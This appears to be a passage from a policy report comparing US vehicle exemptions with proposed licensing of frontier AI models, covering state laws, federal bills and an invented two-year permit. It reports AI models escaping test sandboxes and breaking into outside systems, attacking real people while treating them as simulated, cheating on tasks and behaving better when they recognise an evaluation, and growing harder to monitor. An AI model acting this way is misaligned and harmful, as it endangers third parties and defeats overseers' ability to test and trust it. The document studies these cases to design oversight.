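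| Official approval before release | No | No | No | No |

The state laws center on a safety framework, in which a developer explains when it would consider a model's abilities dangerous, how it tests for them, what precautions it then takes, and how it decides whether to release the model. The developer must follow the framework it publishes. But it also chooses the thresholds, so a company with a lax framework can comply fully and still release a dangerous model.

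The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments, which she signed in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's.

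A developer must also publish a report on each new or substantially changed model, covering its intended uses and restrictions. The largest companies must include the results of the risk assessment. In California, the company may publish the report on the day of release, so officials and outside experts have no guaranteed time to read it before the public starts using the model.

New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, far less than California's 15 days, as Pozza, Scott and White point out. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the law and can accept a federal reporting rule as a substitute for the state's, according to the law firm Davis Polk. In Illinois, the reports go to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards*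 (2026).

The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. Under SB 53, the theft of a model or a loss of control over it counts as an incident only if someone is injured or dies. In 2026, AI models broke into outside companies' systems during tests, but nobody was hurt. California's developers would have had to report those events only if another part of the definition applied, such as the one covering a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring.

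From 2028, Illinois will also require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents this as a move from transparency to verification. But the auditor mainly checks whether the company has complied, a much narrower task than judging whether its framework is good enough. Because audits happen once a year rather than before each release, the public may have used a model for months before an auditor looks at it.

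The state penalties are small for companies of this size. A fine of $1 million is 0.2 percent of the revenue at which the heavier duties begin. The EU's maximum fine for a company with €10 billion in revenue would be €300 million.

The EU also covers more models. Article 53 of its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Most open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

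A voluntary code of practice specifies some of the details. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to send the Commission a report on each such model, normally before putting it on the market. The Commission doesn't have to approve the report before release. Signatories also accept deadlines for a first incident report, from two days for a severe disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for less urgent harms.

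The EU stands out for the power it has after release. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order its provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A recall works for a model that people use through the company's own servers, but it is close to useless if anyone can download and copy the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

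### An approval requirement made by order

The closest thing to a federal approval requirement in the United States came from export law. In June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic, the developer of Claude, to get US approval before foreign nationals could use two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of export controls unprecedented. Anthropic responded by blocking the models for all users, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, which complained that the government had given no public explanation.

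The export order was much cruder than a vehicle exemption, for which NHTSA must publish its reasons. An export order aimed at one company gives other developers little idea what they would have to show to avoid a similar order.

President Trump also signed an executive order on powerful models around the start of June, but the cooperation it sought was voluntary, according to Quartz (2026).

### Compulsory testing without a pass mark

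The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, proposed by U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, would bar anyone from deploying a system trained with more than 10^26 operations unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme. Publishing a model's weights would count as deployment. Developers would have to hand over their code, training data and model weights on request, and anyone who broke the rules would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

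The department would test how easily people could misuse a model and how likely it was to escape control, then give the developer a formal report. The bill sets no result that a model must achieve, so a developer that took part could still release its model after receiving an alarming report. The programme's purpose is to gather evidence, and within 360 days the department would have to recommend a permanent system, including possible licensing requirements. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

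The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, assessed the bill favourably in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), partly because the government would learn what developers were building. That is a sound reason to test before regulating. However, the bill sets no deadline for the tests and does not specify whether a developer must wait for them to finish. If officials interpreted "participate" as requiring developers to wait, a slow department could delay a release indefinitely, much as NHTSA's silence held up GM.

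The definitions would also cause problems if Congress later made passing the tests a condition of getting a licence. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions. Every current chatbot does that occasionally, so a licence that prohibited it would be impossible to obtain.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It would place duties on developers in three tiers:

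- Any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would publish a report before or at release and report critical incidents within 72 hours.
- A "large" developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also publish a safety framework, register with the government and undergo a yearly compliance audit.
- A "very large" developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period, would also hire a government-licensed verifier to assess its precautions continuously.

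Unlike the state laws, the bill would let federal officials set minimum requirements for frameworks. It would also define an incident more broadly than SB 53 does, counting theft of a model's weights or loss of control even if nobody was hurt.

The licensed verifier would judge whether the company's precautions are adequate, which an Illinois auditor need not do. The bill defines precautions as adequate if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. It gives no figures for either, so two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

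Verifiers would report at least every six months, so a company could release a model between reports. If the verifier found a weakness, the company would have 14 days to explain what it had done or intended to do about it. The bill doesn't itself require the company to follow the verifier's recommendations, though later regulations could. A verifier that found an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

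The Secretary could then block the model. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with certain weapons, engaging in serious misconduct without human oversight, or evading control. A provisional order would take effect at once and lapse within 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it by making a new finding.

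An order could cover the whole model or only certain users and uses. It could also apply to development and a company's internal use before any release. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

A developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days after that to decide. If both took all the time allowed, the Secretary would have five days left to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed. Until then, no court could review the provisional order except on constitutional grounds, so a company could lose six weeks of sales to a mistaken order.

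How often the Secretary could use this power depends on the meaning of "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". A risk can be present today even if the disaster is years away, so the Secretary could argue that any model with a material chance of causing a disaster qualifies. A court might instead require evidence that harm was close, in which case a model's inadequate precautions alone would not justify an emergency order.

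The bill would override state laws on the same subjects. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. The bill would also make the emergency power the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. They could not issue another export order like the one against Anthropic on those grounds.

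LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the bill beyond its referral to two committees in July. According to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026), co-sponsor Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee vote in September and new language on containing models during tests. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and the president still opposed regulation. Either this bill or the MONITOR Act, which would require actual approval before release, will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first.

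### Anthropic's draft

In June 2026 Anthropic called for "more serious and binding regulation of AI", according to Quartz. In October Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. A spokesperson said the bill represented Anthropic's June proposals, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

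The draft sets almost the same threshold as the FRONTIER Act, more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage, and also requires the risk to be imminent. But according to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to issue the order, and the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm its developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

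The evaluators would also be weaker. They would register with the department but would not need a licence, and developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Hashim added that the department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, even though the draft would override state laws. But he considered the draft's provisions on company security, containment failures and AI that automates AI research better than those in the FRONTIER Act.

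Anthropic understandably wanted a judge involved, since the Commerce Department had restricted its models four months earlier. A court would make it harder for officials to punish a company they disliked. But while a new model stayed on sale, the government would have to prove that it was about to cause a catastrophe, often using evidence that only the developer has.

The FRONTIER Act handles this better because its provisional order gives officials time to investigate a model that may be dangerous, and the automatic lapse limits the damage if they are wrong. Letting courts review provisional orders earlier would address most of Anthropic's concern without requiring the government to win a case first.

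*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that safety advocates thought the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

### The case for a licence

Markus Anderljung and colleagues made an early and influential case for stronger control in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They came from universities, research institutes and AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and they argued that frontier models differ from most products in three ways. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, so a developer may not discover them until after training or even after release. Users find ways around the safeguards on a released model. A model can also spread beyond anyone's control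 once somebody steals or publishes its weights.

Together these points explain why checking after release, as NHTSA does with cars, might come too late. The paper called for governments to develop safety standards, require developers to register and report, and ensure compliance. It discussed licensing as one way to ensure compliance, citing aviation, drugs and banking, where companies commonly need permission before they operate. It also acknowledged that licensing could burden innovation and let established companies capture the regulator.

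The state laws have since adopted much of the reporting, and Illinois has added audits. Those tools are less able to address the paper's argument for acting before release, because a report published on release day cannot stop a model from spreading.

### The case against

A licence would make it harder for new companies to compete, though the direct cost may be modest for a frontier model. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need about 69 million hours to perform 10^26 operations, which would cost roughly $140 million at $2 an hour. A few million dollars of safety testing would add little to that. Delay is a bigger problem, because an established developer can keep selling its previous model while it waits for approval, but a start-up may have nothing else to sell.

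Tiers like those in the FRONTIER Act would help, because a company that had spent only $140 million would have to submit reports but not undergo audits. But training gets more efficient, so a cheaper model below the threshold may eventually match one that is above it today. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would let officials propose a new definition, which Congress would have to approve.

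Critics also doubt that a regulator could judge the models, since developers have most of the experts and know their own systems best. Private verifiers would take on some of the work, and the FRONTIER Act would let the government revoke a verifier's licence for approving a model with inadequate precautions. But the bill would also protect verifiers from almost all lawsuits over disasters, which gives them less reason to be careful. Licensed verifiers are still better than leaving the judgment to developers, provided the government has enough experts of its own to notice a bad assessment.

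Open models pose the hardest problem. Researchers can examine them closely, and small companies can build on them without depending on a large developer. If a licence required the developer to be able to withdraw its model, no model with published weights could qualify. Yet permission before release matters most for open models, because an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would bind the developer and anyone knowingly working with it, but not a stranger who had already downloaded the weights. A licence could deal with this by setting a stricter test for publishing weights than for offering a model through a company's own servers, although it would not stop developers abroad from publishing theirs.

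There is also a constitutional objection. Zvi reports in *RTFB* that Will Duffield of the Cato Institute called an earlier model bill "abjectly unconstitutional" prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before it occurs. A licence that depended on a model's opinions would be very vulnerable to this objection. One that depended on whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon would be easier to defend, but courts have not settled how far free speech protections extend to AI models.

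Even a lawful licensing system run by capable officials would need a standard for refusing a licence. Hawley and Blumenthal would have the Energy Department gather evidence before recommending a standard. Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers would weigh benefits against risks using government-approved methods. Anthropic's draft would have a court judge each model individually. If Congress required approval today, officials would first have to decide how much danger was acceptable and what evidence could show that a model stayed below that level.

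## What the vehicle cases share and which parts carry over to frontier models

NHTSA received exemption requests for five of the six vehicles below. Tesla put the sixth on the road without asking for one.

| Vehicle | Rules in the way | NHTSA's safety finding | Cap | Main terms | Time to decide | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuro R2X | Three requirements of one standard | At least as safe as a compliant version | 2,500 in any 12 months | Crash data, reports every 90 days, stop order | Just under 16 months | Granted February 2020, expired 2022 |
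| GM Cruise AV | 16 standards | None | – | – | No decision in almost 3 years | Withdrawn 2020 |
| Ford's automated vehicle | 7 standards | None | – | – | No decision in 18 months | Withdrawn 2023 |
| GM Cruise Origin | 6 standards | None | – | – | No decision in 29 months | Shelved 2024 |
| Zoox robotaxi | Parts of 8 standards | At least as safe overall as a compliant vehicle | 2,500 in any 12 months | Monthly reports, operating limits that NHTSA can change by letter | 343 days | Granted July 2026 |
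| Tesla Cybercab | Disputed, but probably the brake rule at least | None | None | None | No application | Paid rides since September 2026, under investigation |

NHTSA based both grants on a comparison of equipment. When a design raised the question of whether software could replace a driver, the agency spent years without reaching a decision. It eventually found a way to exempt Zoox, using the exemption's terms to govern how the vehicles drove.

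People who propose licences for frontier models usually compare them with medicines rather than cars. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a system in which a regulator makes a firm test its product and uses the results to decide what the firm may do next. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes such a system for frontier models and cites the US regulators of drugs and aviation as successes. A vehicle exemption is a narrower kind of approval, because a company needs one only for a design that doesn't meet a standard.

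Carpenter and Ezell, both at Harvard, are more doubtful about the comparison. They argue that drug approval works because the regulator can identify the product, measure its risks and see when a firm is developing or testing it. Several of these assumptions fail for frontier models. The vehicle scheme depends on similar assumptions, and some of its parts carry over to AI much better than others.

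### A ban to be exempted from

Nuro applied for an exemption because it could not legally sell the R2X without mirrors. As of December 2026, no US law requires developers to get approval before releasing a frontier model, so nobody would need a provisional permit if a regulator offered one.

The ban also gives companies a reason to produce evidence. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) points out that drug companies comply because they cannot enter the market otherwise, while rich technology firms can budget for fines. Carpenter and Ezell add that a drug company earns most from its newest products, so even a profitable company wants to stay on good terms with the regulator that will judge its next drug. This incentive should be at least as strong for AI developers, who replace their best models every few months.

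The export order that took Anthropic's newest models off the market in June 2026 worked like a ban with no published way to get an exemption. According to the Cato Institute, OpenAI also delayed the rollout of ChatGPT-5.6 after a reported request from the White House. Cato opposes drug-style approval of AI, but it argued that this informal process was in some ways worse because nobody knew what had made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough.

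A statutory ban would have to answer the first of those questions in advance. Vehicle standards do this fairly well, since any engineer can read the brake standard and see that it requires a foot control. Tesla's certification shows that a company may still dispute whether such a rule covers its product, and a ban on releasing "dangerous" models would invite that dispute every time. A better ban would depend on something a developer can check for itself, such as the computing power used to train the model or the result of a specified test. It would also cover some harmless models, but their developers should be able to get permits quickly.

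### A stand-in for the compliant twin

NHTSA could compare the R2X with a compliant version of the same vehicle, so it never had to decide how safe a delivery vehicle should be in absolute terms. This comparison isn't possible for a frontier model because no standard describes what a compliant model would be like.

The developer's previous model is the most practical substitute. The same tests work on both, and the regulator can look up what went wrong with the older one. But perhaps nobody showed that the older model was safe, and imprecise tests can miss small increases in risk. If each release were 10 percent riskier than the last, and a developer released six models a year, its models would be about three times as risky after two years. The regulator could prevent this drift by comparing every new model with the same reference model for the whole period.

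A regulator could instead ask what people can already do without the model, using search engines, textbooks and AI models that anyone can download. This comparison makes sense for advice on weapons, since a model that only repeats what is in a library book adds little danger. But it lets each developer justify a release by pointing to its competitors. A model that would have been unacceptable in January could become acceptable by June because another company had released a similar one.

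The closest match to NHTSA's method would be to compare the same model with its safeguards on and off. This would measure how well the safeguards work but, like the comparison in Nuro's case, would miss any risk that both versions share.

A narrow product, such as Utah's prescription renewals, can reasonably be compared with a human professional, much as a robotaxi can be compared with a human driver. The comparison is harder for a frontier model, which does more than any one profession covers and can work in a million conversations at once.

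All of these still require a regulator to decide how much risk is acceptable, a decision the compliant twin let NHTSA avoid. A fixed reference model comes closest to avoiding it, but somebody still has to decide that the reference model's risk was tolerable.

### What to count instead of vehicles

The cap of 2,500 vehicles limits risk because each vehicle can be in only one place and drive only so many miles a year, but a developer can start another copy of a model whenever it has a free chip. Carpenter and Ezell list the difficulty of defining the regulated product as one reason frontier models fit approval regulation badly. A drug stays the same molecule, while a developer can retrain a model or connect it to new tools and keep selling it under the same name.

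A developer can easily count users if the model runs on its own servers. But a company's account may represent one person or fifty thousand, and one person may run hundreds of agents (copies of a model that carry out long tasks with little supervision). Limiting the number of users makes sense at the start, when the developer can choose customers it knows. It does much less to prevent harm that a single malicious user could cause.

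Tasks are a better equivalent of miles, but they vary far more. The regulator could learn almost nothing from ten million recipe requests about the risk of letting the same model run a company's network for a day, so it would need separate counts for different kinds of work.

State laws decide which models to cover by how much computing power went into training them. A limit on the computing power used to run a model would be closer to the fleet cap, because it would bound how much all the copies can do together. Developers already meter this use to bill for it. However, engineers keep reducing the computing power that models need for the same work, so a fixed limit would allow more work each year.

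Limiting which tools a model can use is probably the most useful restriction. A model that can only answer questions has far fewer ways to cause damage than one with internet access, passwords and permission to run code. This kind of limit resembles the operational design domain more than the cap, and NHTSA's letters to Zoox show how to use it. The regulator would allow a few tools at first and add others as the model's record justified them. For a hosted model, the developer's servers control which tools it can reach, so an inspector can check the settings.

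### Limits on capability and the perplexity proposal

In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in November 2026 to limit the capabilities of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The limits would change over time, and a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

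This proposal is close to a staged permit, but Constantin noted that the post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of having no limits. That is harsh for an opening proposal, but NHTSA's cap binds companies because Congress wrote a number into the law.

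OpenAI suggested perplexity as a shared measure of progress. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict text. It assigns a probability to every possible next piece. If the pieces that actually came next had probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the correct piece a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Lower is better for both. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures on 22 November. They fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for more recent models, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI*.

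Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing the company's loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) stressed that loss does not reflect the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. This stage teaches it skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. A limit on loss would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also reports Anthropic's concern that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

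Models with similar loss or perplexity can differ widely in capability. Lorica reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had nearly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observed that the perplexity figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little, although the models are almost three years apart. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that capability rose about half as fast among open reasoning models with the same perplexity as among the best open models overall. If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a strict limit on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress.

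Companies could also cheat. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It would give every Z a probability of zero, and since −ln 0 is infinite, its perplexity would be infinite. An auditor would easily spot this, but catching subtler versions might require reading the training code and data. Larsen and colleagues also warn that companies would keep discovering better methods without using them, so a company that broke the limit, or a thief who stole the methods, could catch up very quickly. They still support the proposal as one part of a larger system. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, who supports it on the same basis.

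Perplexity is therefore a weak cap on its own, but it would work well as a trigger for inspection. A developer can measure it when pretraining ends, before reinforcement learning makes the model more capable and long before there are any users to count. A perplexity threshold is more like the 25 mph limit on low-speed vehicles than the 2,500-vehicle limit. However, nobody can yet work out from a model's perplexity what it will be able to do, whereas an engineer can work out from a vehicle's speed and weight how hard it will hit someone.

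### Recall

A developer that runs a model only on its own servers can stop every copy at once, as Zoox can with its fleet. Anthropic did this after the export order, and Claude Fable came back weeks later with new guardrails that limit its abilities and pass more requests to weaker models, according to the Cato Institute.

A developer cannot recall published weights, so approval to publish them is permanent in practice, even if the permit has an expiry date. It cannot recall stolen weights either, so any provisional permit has to require security against theft, even for a hosted model.

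Withdrawing a hosted model also doesn't undo the effects of its past use. Code it wrote stays in other companies' products, and thieves keep the data it helped them steal. Carpenter and Ezell give the potential for risks to spread from one place to another as one reason approval regulation fits AI badly. Recall is still one of the best parts of the vehicle scheme to copy, but it works only if somebody notices the problem early.

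### Honest evidence

NHTSA learned from the Cruise crash that a company's report can be mostly accurate and still leave out the worst part. A frontier developer's report can do the same, and the model itself may also behave differently during a test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars that reduced their pollution during emissions tests, but its engineers had deliberately written software to recognise those tests, whereas a frontier model can recognise tests without anyone programming it to.

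The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96 percent of runs in one pre-release test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技.

Suppose a regulator runs 1,000 tests and sees no misbehaviour. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3 percent on the true rate. Now suppose that in 960 of those runs the model considered that it might be under evaluation. If the regulator discards them, 40 remain and the upper bound rises to about 7 percent. Discarding them all is too strict, since a model can consider that it might be under evaluation and still behave as it always would. But the regulator needs some evidence that the model did so before relying on the lower figure.

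The evidence so far is thin. In its own behavioural audits of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of transcripts, up from 32–36 percent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave almost no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

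*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment which suggests that the effect can be large. On a task designed to tempt it into cheating, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 percent. peralice calls the result very tentative, and it comes from a single artificial task. Still, a regulator who saw only the runs that mentioned the benchmark would have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating almost fivefold.

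A model can make the opposite mistake and treat real people as part of a test. AISI found this when it investigated an incident in its own testing, in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often reasoned, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to think it is in a simulation. A permit should adopt that rule, because otherwise a developer could explain away almost any bad result.

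Monitoring a model in real use avoids part of this problem, but it is also getting harder. Developers often use one AI system to review the actions and written reasoning of another. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make this possible are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected. If OpenAI's first capability limit depends on whether people can still monitor models, these results are a reason to set it soon.

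Complete records help investigators, as crash footage helps NHTSA, but only if someone searches them. After AI models broke into outside systems during tests in 2026, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in July. It found a fourth, from January, only in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, although it had held the evidence for seven months. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A permit should therefore require the developer to keep transcripts and give independent investigators access to them.

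### Harm before release

A commercial exemption starts to matter when a company wants to sell its vehicle or charge for rides. Approval at that stage would come too late for frontier models, because they can cause harm during testing. The incidents that Anthropic disclosed all happened during cybersecurity evaluations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. *Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts how an OpenAI agent left a supposedly isolated test in July 2026 and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs in the AISI incident. AISI had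 deliberately given the model internet access, and the usual cyber safeguards were off.

A permit that applied only to public release would not have covered any of these tests. It would also miss a developer's use of a new model for its own research, which can last for months before customers see the model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that catastrophic harm from certain kinds of misaligned behaviour is more likely to come from use within the company than from outside customers.

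The demonstration exemption is a better precedent than the commercial one because it covers vehicles that are still on trial. Drug regulation has an even closer equivalent. A US company needs approval before it can study an experimental drug in people, and then moves through phases with more and sicker patients. *Certified Safe* argues that developers build frontier models in similar enough stages for a regulator to place checkpoints between them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* already divides its precautions by stage, with isolated test environments during research, close monitoring of internal use, and further protections at release.

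A testing permit could require steps like those AISI took after its incident. The institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, then tightened its control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designed them. It resumed most testing about two months after reporting the incident, as it explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). OpenAI also paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a training environment, according to Constantin. Both pauses were voluntary, but under a permit an escape could trigger one automatically, as a cybersecurity incident did for Nuro's fleet.

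Enforcing such a permit would be harder than policing a release. A release is public, but only a company's staff may know that they have started using a new model internally. Carpenter and Ezell note that drug approval depends on the regulator being able to observe development and testing, and that this is easier when an industry has few firms. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, but the regulator would still need reports on large training runs, protection for whistleblowers and the right to inspect.

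### Frequent small harms and rare large ones

Car crashes are common, and most hurt only a few people, so a regulator can learn a lot from a small fleet's record before many people are hurt. Drug regulators have a similar advantage. Carpenter and Ezell explain that they usually know where to look for side effects, such as liver damage, and have statistical models for estimating how often these occur.

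Some harms from AI also fit this pattern. Fraud, bad medical advice and computer break-ins by AI agents may happen often enough for a regulator to count them, and it could relax or tighten a permit as the numbers changed.

The strongest objection to the vehicle analogy concerns the disasters that lead people to propose licences. Suppose a regulator would accept one catastrophe in every 1,000 years of a model's operation. By the rule of three, it would need about 3,000 years without a catastrophe to confirm that the model met this standard. A larger deployment would provide experience faster, but it would also increase the danger. The regulator also cannot assume that it has thought of every kind of disaster. Carpenter and Ezell call this Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risks with known odds from situations where nobody knows the odds.

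On this view, a provisional permit is the wrong tool. NHTSA could let Nuro and Zoox operate while it learned from the results because the worst likely outcome was a limited number of crashes. If the worst outcome of a trial is thousands of deaths, the regulator may need to prevent the trial itself. Two years without a disaster would prove very little, but the developer and the public might take them as proof of safety, and an official permit would encourage that mistake.

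This argument is correct about what a clean record can prove, so regulators can't simply copy the staged increases that suit a robotaxi fleet. A regulator should not let a developer move to a more dangerous model just because a less dangerous one caused no disaster. It would need direct evidence about each new model, for example that skilled testers could not get useful help with a biological weapon from it, even with the safeguards off. These tests don't depend on accidents happening, but they are less convincing if the model may be hiding its abilities. Once a model can provide that help, the regulator has to rely on tests of the safeguards, and a single safeguard failure could be enough to cause a disaster.

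But the argument does not support the present arrangement, in which developers release the same models without a permit. If regulators had refused Nuro's exemption, the same software would still have driven a van with mirrors. If a regulator refused to issue permits for frontier models without also banning their release, the models would stay in use and the regulator would know less about them. A permit is better than that if officials can deny it and its terms deal mainly with access to dangerous tools, the security of the model weights and the power to stop the model at once. Carpenter and Ezell do not reject approval regulation for AI, and they think that better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could solve some of the problems they identify.

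## A worked example: a two-year provisional permit for a frontier model

The permit below is invented, as are the company (Larkfield), its model (Tern) and the federal regulator ("the agency"). Tern runs only on Larkfield's servers. It works as an agent, so a customer can ask it to fix a program or reconcile accounts and it carries out the steps itself, using whatever tools it has. Larkfield wants to sell it in the United States for two years. Most of the numbers in the permit could reasonably be higher or lower, but Larkfield needs specific numbers to plan around, and the agency needs them to enforce the permit.

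### The ban and who has to apply

In this example, Congress bans deploying a covered model without a permit. A model is covered if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in the state laws, or if it is smaller but reaches a set score on the agency's tests of dangerous abilities. Quartz reported that Anthropic's June 2026 proposal set the threshold at 10^25 operations. That lower threshold would cover more models, including more harmless ones.

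Larkfield can work out before training whether it will cross a computing threshold. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI policy, calls such thresholds promising, but adds that reasoning models also improve when they use more computing power to answer, so the rules may need to focus more on capabilities. The test score does focus on capabilities, but a small developer cannot be sure whether its model will score above or below the cutoff until the model exists.

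The illustrative law exempts nobody, because a model that can help someone build a weapon is just as dangerous if it belongs to a company with little revenue. Exempting such companies would help start-ups, but the law instead scales the application fee to revenue.

"Deploy" includes use inside the company. Larkfield may run Tern in a sealed test environment after notifying the agency, but it needs a permit before its own engineers use Tern for ordinary work, such as research on the next model. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill from three members of the House, also covers internal use. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment.

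A lighter rule would only require information. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, as Rep. Whitesides's office describes it, would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests frontier models, to track how AI systems develop later ones. This rule would be much easier to run, and officials would not have to approve a company's research tools. But Larkfield could spend a year using Tern to build a more capable successor that no official had examined. The ban is worth the extra burden if inspectors can enter the company and staff can safely report violations.

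Larkfield cannot avoid the permit by moving abroad, because the ban applies to anyone who offers a covered model to American customers, but it could escape the limits on internal use. *From Turing to Tomorrow* warns that strict British rules might deny people the benefits of AI without reducing global risk much. That risk is smaller for the United States, since few developers would give up its market, but a permit cannot stop a foreign company from publishing weights that anyone can download.

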